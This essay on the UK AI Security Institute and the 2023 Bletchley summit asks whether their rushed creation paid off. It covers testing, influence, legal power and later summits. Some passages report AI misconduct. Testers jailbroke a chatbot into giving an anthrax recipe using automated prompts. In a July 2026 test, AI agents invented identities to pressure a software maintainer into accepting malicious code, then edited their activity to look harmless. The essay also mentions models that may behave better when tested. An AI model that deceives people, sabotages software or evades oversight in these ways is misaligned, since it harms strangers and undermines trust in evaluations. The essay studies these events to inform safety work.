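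Matt Clifford's connection to the movement is less clear. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. In April, ministers asked him to advise them on developing the Taskforce while they looked for a chair, so he was involved during the 55 days when its purpose was shifting. He later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. The government's announcements do not record which parts of the design were his. They describe him as an entrepreneur and the head of a research agency, so a defender who wants to count his work as the movement's needs evidence that he shared its beliefs about how little time was left.

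Donelan also acted before Hogarth arrived, recruiting Rajkumar in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's AI safety efforts. Ministers then provided money and access to companies, and the intelligence services provided knowledge that no charity could have had. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sat on the advisory board alongside the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security. Hogarth gave much of the credit to civil servants little known outside Whitehall.

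The UK case also supports Barnett's view that advances in language models did more than campaigning to prompt governments to act. In her foreword to the November policy paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Without the movement, the government would probably still have set up some kind of AI taskforce, because its April plans were based so heavily on growth and public services. It is much less likely that the Taskforce would have concentrated on catastrophic risks by September, or found people able to test for them. The movement therefore had a large influence on the Institute's focus and staffing, and less on the decision to create it.

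That makes the Institute a partial counterexample. People who felt short of time influenced an important government project and helped carry it out quickly. But ministers made the final decisions. They had other reasons to hurry, and they rejected the regulation that Hogarth's sense of urgency had led him to recommend. If urgency in AI safety produces bad ideas, the government may have filtered some of them out.

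### What speed cost at the time

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce would need to test. The government published the main safeguards against conflicts of interest on the day it appointed him. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and officials promised further measures for each potential conflict from the day he started. He sold his stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and which the New York Times reported in 2026 might soon be worth $900 billion. The government moved fast but still applied the necessary conflict-of-interest checks, which buyers of protective equipment in 2020 had not always done.

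Smaller conflicts of interest were harder to avoid because so few people had the right experience. Christiano advised the Taskforce, for example, while one of its partners, ARC Evals, had grown out of the research centre he co-founded. Former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind also joined the Taskforce, which would test those companies' models. Even with more time, the Taskforce would have had hardly anyone to hire if it had excluded everyone with such ties. The first progress report stated that the department's normal conflicts policy covered all appointments, but it did not explain how officials applied it to partners.

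Speed did more harm in the negotiations over access to models. On 12 June Sunak told a London technology conference that the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access". TIME found that officials had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the promise meant. Officials did not know whether they would receive the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let researchers examine its inner workings. The alternative was to question a model through a chat window on the company's own computers, where its staff might be able to watch.

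The government asked AI companies for the weights of their models. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government might oblige them to do the same for others. Relations grew strained. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. To prevent spying on the tests, the companies agreed not to log them and not to make individual testers identify themselves.

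This looks mildly hasty. A few days of advice from experienced testers would probably have shown officials that they could start without the weights and spared them a quarrel with companies whose goodwill they needed. But if officials had settled every detail before the announcement, they might not have got the promise at all. Access was still uncertain well into the autumn. Sunak said on 26 October that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had been working with them since June "to secure" that access, which suggests that the work was unfinished.

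The Taskforce's purpose also kept changing. In April the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *The United Kingdom Announces That It Will Devote £100 Million* (2023) that the Taskforce would develop models to rival ChatGPT, a reasonable reading of a press release about building "sovereign" capabilities. By September Hogarth was describing its mission as building a research team to evaluate risks. He answered questions in public from a House of Lords committee (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), and a week later, on 19 September, the government told Parliament about the new name (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Parliament therefore had some chance to examine the change, but only after it had largely happened.

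When the Institute opened, it dropped two of its three original jobs. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department would take over finding new uses of AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Neither of the 2023 progress reports mentions the public-service trials that ministers had expected by late October. Narrowing the remit probably helped the Institute, because a team of a few dozen could not have done all three jobs well, but it let down anyone who had expected the £100 million to improve hospitals and schools.

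Some outside organisations broadly approved of Sunak's approach but mildly criticised ministers for paying too much attention to future dangers. After his October speech, the CBI (2023), which represents British businesses, welcomed his refusal to rush into regulation but asked him to balance work on frontier AI with help for companies adopting the technology now. In *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the Institute but stressed the harm that AI could already do.

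The Taskforce's appointments give the complaint more weight. Of the first seven members of its advisory board, two were AI researchers, three worked in national security, one was a doctor and the last was Clifford. None was appointed as a specialist in law, employment or discrimination. In October, Hogarth recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI for social harms, but by February she had left her post as a research director, partly to concentrate on other projects. In its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), the trade association techUK called her departure a notable loss. Hogarth also announced in February that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford, would lead the Institute's work on AI's effects on society.

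## What the Institute has achieved

By November 2026 the Institute was three years old and worked for its third prime minister. Ministers have called it world-leading throughout, but governments usually praise the bodies they pay for. A defender who counts the Institute as a success should be able to show four things:

1. It did the job that ministers gave it.
2. Its work changed what AI developers or governments did.
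3. It lasted.
4. Its benefits exceeded its costs.

The policy paper of November 2023 is the fairest standard for judging whether the Institute did its job, because ministers wrote it before anyone knew how things would turn out. The Institute's work counts as influence only if it led to something specific, such as a repaired flaw or a new policy, and outside confirmation is stronger evidence than the Institute's own account. The Institute counts as lasting if ministers who did not help found it kept its funding, staff and main work, since its name could survive without any of these. The downsides include any harm it caused and what the same money and people could have done elsewhere.

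### The job ministers gave it

The policy paper gave the Institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government also listed three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing what it learned with governments, companies and the public.

Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the Institute's staff had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary. They used three main methods. Automated tests asked a model hundreds of questions to assess its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then "red-teamed" the model by playing an attacker who wants its help. Finally, in studies resembling drug trials, the Institute gave novices or students an AI model and measured whether it made them better at a potentially harmful task.

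Staff also built Inspect, a software platform for running such tests, and made it free for anyone to use. According to Ilott and Leung, by late 2024 other governments and some leading developers had adopted it, and the Institute was adding dozens of its own tests.

The team has grown from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's website. The Institute receives £66 million a year, has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power, and can give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In May 2026 The Star reported that the Institute's total government backing was £360 million.

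In December 2025 the Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed the main findings. Models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on hour-long software engineering tasks rose from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time.

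The AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, as reported in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Institute also tracks "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It found that recent ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

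Figures like these give officials warning, but the Institute has still been surprised. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the December report found early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments and no spontaneous harmful behaviour, though it advised tracking such signs early. About seven months later, models the Institute was testing tried to deceive real people on the internet, and staff admitted they had not expected anything so severe.

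### Repaired flaws

The best evidence that the Institute makes models safer is that developers have fixed problems its staff found. The Economist reported in February 2026 that the Institute had discovered several serious flaws that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before launching the model.

The New York Times article reprinted by The Star described how four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said staff pass such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

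Davies was describing his own team's work, and the public cannot inspect most of the flaws or the repairs. However, the Institute's testers used to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, within minutes, and with a later generation of models they needed several hours. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the Institute's staff still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers also have their own safety teams, so the Institute can claim only part of the credit.

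A cyber evaluation in 2026 brought the Institute wider attention. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In the following weeks the Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in far less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

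The Institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The testing alone does not show that OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### Influence on governments

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was quoting *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its chief strategy officer. They said they were "highly uncertain" about that conclusion, but warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

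Burnham said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wanted G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" at their November 2027 summit. So the Institute's evidence reached the head of the government and became part of his case for a major policy. But he had other reasons to act. The previous week, an AI-assisted cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The compact is still only a proposal, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

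Foreign governments have shown interest too. After the Mythos evaluation, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the Institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May the Institute agreed to share research and information about frontier AI with Australia's new institute, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) said might include coordinated tests and staff exchanges.

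The Star reported in May that the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting models. The similarity does not prove that American officials copied Britain, and agreements to cooperate count for less than changes in policy. The Institute has clearly influenced how governments study AI, but there is much less evidence that it has changed the rules they impose on developers.

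### Praise for its work and praise for its speed

The Economist headed its February article "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". The New York Times saw the Institute's value in putting people with technical knowledge inside government, where officials often depend on what companies tell them. Olivia Shen, who studies technology policy at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that other countries had used the Institute as a template. Her praise carries some weight because she doesn't work for the British government, although she helped organise a visit to Australia by Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer.

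Other admirers emphasise the Institute's funding and results. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* called it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. EasternEye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* argued that its discoveries had changed the debate since 2023, when critics expected it to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work.

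The New York Times mentioned how quickly the Institute reported on Mythos. But by then its staff had been building tests for more than two years, so the report's speed is weak evidence about whether ministers were right to open the Institute so quickly. The Institute's website describes it as "like a startup in the government", but none of its outside admirers argues that it would have been worse if it had opened six months later.

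### No power to compel anyone

The Institute cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and ministers intended this limit. According to the 2023 policy paper, the Institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Defenders can also argue that a company may reveal more to testers who cannot punish it.

However, Institute leaders Ilott and Leung wanted it to have a stronger position. In 2024 they welcomed a government plan to define its role in law, which they thought would help give it the power and independence it needed. The planned AI bill would also have made it an arm's-length body, as described in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

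By October 2025 ministers sounded less keen. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the Institute would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). A year later ministers were "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the Institute still tested models under voluntary agreements.

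Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026. Mint reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the Institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the Institute, saying only certain American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

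In a letter to MPs earlier that month, before news of the White House request broke, de Zoete had acknowledged that the Institute lacked Anthropic's latest model but said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra. The dispute over the request eased quickly. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the White House had withdrawn it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the same day that staff were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

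Narayan said in a speech that he had spent weeks negotiating to keep that access (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He also said that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A British law could strengthen the Institute's position with companies, but it would not bind the American government.

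### What the Institute cannot see or will not publish

Testing a finished model shows how it behaves when questioned but may not reveal why. The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their leading models, but the Institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both statements could be true if developers discuss their methods with its staff but do not hand over training data or records.

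This gap matters most if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, which the Institute is studying. Stuart Harvey, who runs Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making openness a condition of doing business there. The threat might work, since companies want customers. But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and a company could respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first.

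The Institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. The 2023 paper promised to "make its work available to the world", but also said that some findings would need careful handling. Ilott and Leung explained that many results contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold a method for extracting an anthrax recipe, but it leaves outsiders unable to check claims that the Institute's reputation partly depends on. Publishing how many serious flaws it found, and how many the developers fixed, would help outsiders check those claims without revealing much sensitive material.

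### The incident of July 2026

In August 2026 the Institute disclosed that AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, had acted against real people during one of its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually detailed. To compare an old simulated computer network with a new one, staff had seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

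In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

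Staff ended the runs within an hour of the first security alert, and the Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice in such tests. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules.

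EasternEye presented the agents' behaviour as a discovery that justified the Institute's existence. The discovery was valuable, but the Institute made it by exposing strangers to a risk they had not accepted. The Institute has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and extra checks on whether tasks are solvable. It also asked METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to review the incident.

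None of the Institute's critics traces any of these weaknesses to its quick start in 2023, and neither does the Institute in its own report on the incident. Earlier models had seemed safe enough to use with open internet access, and the Institute admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This failure to keep up came nearly three years after the founding, in what the Institute called a routine evaluation.

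A critic could still fault the Institute's lack of legal power. Ministers could open it quickly partly because they did not wait for Parliament to pass a law, and a slower start might have given it firmer authority. But the government that later planned such a law had more than a year to introduce one and then cooled on the idea, so waiting could easily have produced neither an institute nor a law.

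### Three prime ministers

Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, eight months after he opened the Institute. His successor, Keir Starmer, kept it, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It was to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the changes "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The Institute also gained a team on criminal misuse and closer links with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

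In 2023, ministers promised that the first tests would include biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but the new focus left this work out. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from its scope. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the defence links and warned that using frontier AI in national security could create dangers.

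The Institute still studies how chatbots influence people, and it published experiments on political persuasion in the journal *Science*. But because of a later political decision, it failed to do part of what the founding paper set out for it on bias.

In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced Ilott as the Institute's interim director. Transformer expected the appointment to cement the focus on national security. By September 2026 the director was De Zoete, a technology investor who had once been the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung became vice-chair that month (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Hogarth was still chair, and Burnikell had been at the Institute from the beginning.

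Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and promptly abolished the department that housed the Institute. He gave Narayan a seat in cabinet, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). He also moved the Institute to the centre of government, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* says also contains Downing Street. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes a new AI Taskforce alongside the Institute, separate from Hogarth's, that works on growth and public services. The Institute gave up much the same work when it opened in 2023.

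The Institute has lasted. A Labour government inherited it from the Conservatives and kept it, and it outlived its parent department with its funding, much of its leadership and its main work intact. Its independence is less secure. It now sits closer to the prime minister than before, although the planned bill had proposed moving it to arm's length. That should help its warnings reach him, but it could make it harder to publish findings that embarrass him. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

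### Weighing benefits against costs

No one has published a reliable estimate of what the Institute's work is worth, but by a rough calculation it would have to achieve little to cover its budget of £66 million a year. If a catastrophic attack made possible by AI would cost £100 billion, cutting the annual chance of such an attack by 0.066 percentage points, or about one in 1,500, would be enough.

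That threshold is low, and the repaired biological flaws make it plausible that the Institute meets it. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and the same calculation would justify almost any project said to make catastrophe slightly less likely. The calculation also leaves out harms such as the risk to the people the agents targeted in July and the loss of the work on bias.

The Institute deserves credit only for what others would have missed. Companies test their own models, as do independent groups such as METR, and they would have found some of the flaws without it. Its clearest advantage is access to secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which the founding paper gave as a reason for having a public body. The Institute is least able to publish the results of work that uses this knowledge, so outsiders can hardly judge whether its most distinctive contribution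 is worth the money.

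## The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden at the White House, and it opened 147 days later. The press release, the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no venue and no date beyond "this autumn". According to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023), the government named two people to prepare the meeting 64 days after the announcement. They were Matt Clifford, who had already advised ministers on the Taskforce, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat. On 24 August, the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* gave the dates and the venue, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

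| Date in 2023 | Step | Days before the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | 147 |
| 10 August | Ministers appoint Clifford and Black | 83 |
| 24 August | Ministers announce the venue and dates | 69 |
| 4 September | Ministers publish five objectives and open formal talks | 58 |
| 19 September | The foreign secretary confirms China's invitation | 43 |
| 25 October | Officials publish a discussion paper on frontier AI | 7 |
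| 27 October | AI companies publish their safety policies | 5 |

How fast this looks depends on the starting date. On the first day, Clifford called it "remarkable" to have achieved so much in the ten weeks since the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. The venue had been announced about ten weeks earlier, but the public had known about the summit for 21 weeks. Clifford and Black began formal talks with other countries and AI companies only in early September, which left less than ten weeks for negotiation.

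All of these periods are short for a summit at this level. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027 and will host the group's leaders that November, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. That gives officials about ten months to prepare a summit with a settled membership and established procedures. Clifford and Black had less than three months and also had to work out whom to invite.

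Fear of AI contributed to the hurry. In June, ministers cited the recent expert statement that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. In November, the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants saw a "narrow window" for action because developers would release considerably more powerful models the following year. The hosts wrote that summary, so it is better evidence of British officials' beliefs than of every delegate's. Ministers also had national motives. They boasted in June that leaving the European Union let Britain act "more quickly and agilely", and Reuters reported that Sunak wanted the country to be the home of AI regulation.

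### Choosing the subject and the guests

In June the plan was to discuss the risks of AI in general, "including frontier systems". By 4 September the UK Government had limited the summit to risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's introduction for participants, then focused on two of these risks: misuse, such as a criminal using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems meant to share human values.

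Officials said they had left out bias, misinformation and job losses because they thought existing bodies, including the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), were better placed to deal with them, and they did not want to duplicate that work. They also planned to limit attendance to around 100 people to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came.

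Sunak at first emphasised cooperation with "likeminded allies", and in August UKTN's *Bletchley Park to host UK’s AI safety summit in November* (2023) still described a gathering of "like-minded" nations. But on 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that the government had invited China. The timing was awkward because the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act had already strained relations, as LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported. Around the same time, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" what part China would play.

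The invitation to China divided Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider it and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The South China Morning Post quoted her as saying that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. It also reported that Chinese officials attended both days, but that the hosts held one public meeting on safety and security risks without inviting them.

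Inviting China was a late change to the plan, and many observers later considered it the summit's best decision. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted that key delegates did not confirm until "very late in the day". The government published its list of confirmed countries only in the week of the summit, in a release carried by NEN.

### What the summit produced

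The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, so diplomats must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The signatories recognised that frontier AI brought opportunities and risks, and committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but they set no limits on what companies could build.

The agreement on testing came a day later and had fewer parties. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, but not China. Sunak described the governments involved as "like-minded", according to a Reuters report on Rappler, so the most practical part of the summit still followed the original idea for it.

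The wording on testing was cautious. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after release. They planned to share results with other countries where it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, according to the Chair's Summary. Nobody defined which tests would be enough, and the text set no penalty for refusing them.

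Ministers also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He would chair a group of academics, advised by a panel nominated by the participating countries. The group would summarise existing research without recommending policies, and publish the report before the next summit.

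The companies' safety policies came out of the preparations for the summit. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had requested them. Her request covered nine areas, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), including how the companies would manage risk as their models became more capable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published responses on 27 October.

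The government released its own list of 42 recommended practices that day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best* and found that the companies fell short. A slower timetable might have improved the result here. If officials had published the list a month earlier, the companies would have had to answer it point by point or leave visible gaps. Even so, governments rarely get rival companies to publish such documents without a law, and the published policies gave reviewers something to criticise.

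Finally, the delegates promised to meet again, first in South Korea and then in France. They left their bolder ideas for those meetings. Some wanted to turn voluntary promises into law, or to make developers prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Others suggested that governments should test models during training, or that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

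### Verdicts within weeks

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill concluded that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones". He thought that two weeks earlier, the announcements would have looked like the upper end of plausible outcomes. This standard is useful because it compares the result with what an informed observer expected at the time. He was less impressed by Sunak's deferential interview with Elon Musk, and doubted that other countries would again humour Britain's ambition to lead.

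Hawes and Hall (2023) judged the summit more favourably in *After the Summit*, calling it "more of a success than many people thought it could be". Ben Hawes is a technology consultant, and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had just joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. They praised the organisers for preventing the summit from becoming superficial, and especially welcomed the breadth of support for the declaration, which India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had also joined.

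The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) contains differing views from 15 academics. Robert Trager, who directs a research programme on AI governance, saw real leadership and concrete results but no agreed path to international standards. John Tasioulas, a philosopher, thought the declaration might be largely symbolic, but called China's presence perhaps the biggest achievement. Brent Mittelstadt considered the outcomes a step in the wrong direction, because the organisers had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems.

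Keegan McBride thought Britain had failed to set the rules for AI, since the G7 and an American executive order issued that week had undercut it. Felipe Thomaz, a professor of marketing, suspected that the largest companies had lobbied for safety checks to keep out smaller competitors. His suspicion is hard to test, but some of the praise came from interested parties. In Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), Chris Meserole said Sunak deserved "enormous credit". Meserole ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four leading AI companies.

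Few of these people discussed how quickly the government had organised the summit. Hawes and Hall praised the speed: "It was arranged and delivered fast." Clifford did too, but he was judging his own work. Gill mentioned the quick arrangements and the late confirmations when he explained why success had not been certain, so he seems to have regarded the speed partly as a risk that turned out well.

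None of the Oxford academics judged the pace of the preparations, although Ciaran Martin thought the alternative was no event at all. Two others wanted faster action elsewhere. Ana Valdivia warned that Britain might already be too late in regulating AI, and Trager wanted Bengio to work faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The critics objected to what the organisers chose to discuss and whom they listened to. Their objections offer little support for the urgency critique, but they do not show that speed was harmless, since outsiders could not see which drafts or invitations the organisers had dropped for lack of time.

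### Testing after Bletchley

Companies let the Institute test many of their leading models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the Institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Mint's *AI oversight* notes that the Institute also got early access to Mythos.

The clearest failure came in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute and every other AI safety agency outside the United States, according to Reporter.gr's Greek article *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

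It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its word. The Bletchley text gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country, and mentioned other governments only "as appropriate". An American company that let American officials test its model could claim to have followed the text. The companies had also promised to support tests of the "next iteration" of their models, which in 2023 meant those due in 2024. But Anthropic acted against the spirit of the agreement, since ministers had presented it as the start of lasting cooperation.

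Other governments kept their side of the testing agreement fairly well. They had said they planned to invest in their own model testing, and Britain had offered to help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British assistance. But the number of organisations is weak evidence of their quality. Mint puts the American agency's budget at only $10 million a year, a small fraction of the Institute's.

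### The International AI Safety Report

Of the summit's initiatives, the report commissioned from Bengio continued most steadily. His team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. The team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. A second edition followed in February 2026.

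This is roughly what Trager had asked for. The climate panel takes several years to produce each main assessment, while Bengio's group produced its first version in less than seven months. It could work that quickly partly because it summarised existing research and did not have to agree on recommendations.

The same limit makes the Report's influence hard to measure. It gives officials in countries without an AI institute a common account of what researchers know and where they disagree, so each government may not need to commission its own. But officials who read it must still decide what to do, and people rarely credit a summary of evidence for a particular law or budget. The Report's regular publication shows that the commission lasted, but doesn't show whether the Report has changed what governments do.

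### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The later summits fell behind schedule. Hawes and Hall expected the South Korean meeting in March 2024 and the French one that November, but they took place in May 2024 and February 2025. India hosted the next summit a year later, and Switzerland is due to host another in Geneva in 2027. The gaps between meetings lengthened from about six months to nine and then to twelve.

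The focus of the later summits also changed. The organisers of the Seoul meeting gave innovation and inclusion equal billing with safety, according to techUK. Sixteen companies still committed there to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, which built on the policies Donelan had requested. In Paris, the French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. The American government and the British government, which had started the series, refused to sign the final declaration. The Indian hosts called theirs the AI Impact Summit and emphasised development and wider access to AI.

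Some of this was what critics of Bletchley had wanted when they asked for more countries, more attention to society and less preoccupation with distant dangers. For people who valued the first summit for its focus on catastrophic risk, the series lost its purpose within 15 months. Julian David, the head of techUK, had warned in 2023 that the meetings would not achieve much if they became "a showpiece every six months", according to Computer Weekly. The later summits did not adopt Bletchley's bolder ideas in any binding form.

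By autumn 2026 Britain was trying other ways to bring the main parties together. In September King Charles met in Scotland with executives from leading AI companies, the chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance and a Vatican adviser. In December the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles that grew out of that meeting, one of which was that humans must always remain in control of AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain could convene such meetings partly because it was a pioneer of AI and was not competing with the United States or China.

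### Verdicts from 2026

Commentators in 2026 were more interested in the Institute than in the declaration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that its creation "looks like a more shrewd bet with each passing day", but warned that the Institute depends on companies' goodwill. In September, Mint said Britain had already built the watchdog that the heads of American AI companies were asking for. Reporter.gr said Britain had been among the first countries to attempt a global response, but that the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 had exposed the weakness of that strategy.

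None of them counts the speed of the summit's preparation as a merit or a fault. They do value that Britain acted early, but a government that had started in 2021 could have spent two years preparing a summit and still been early.

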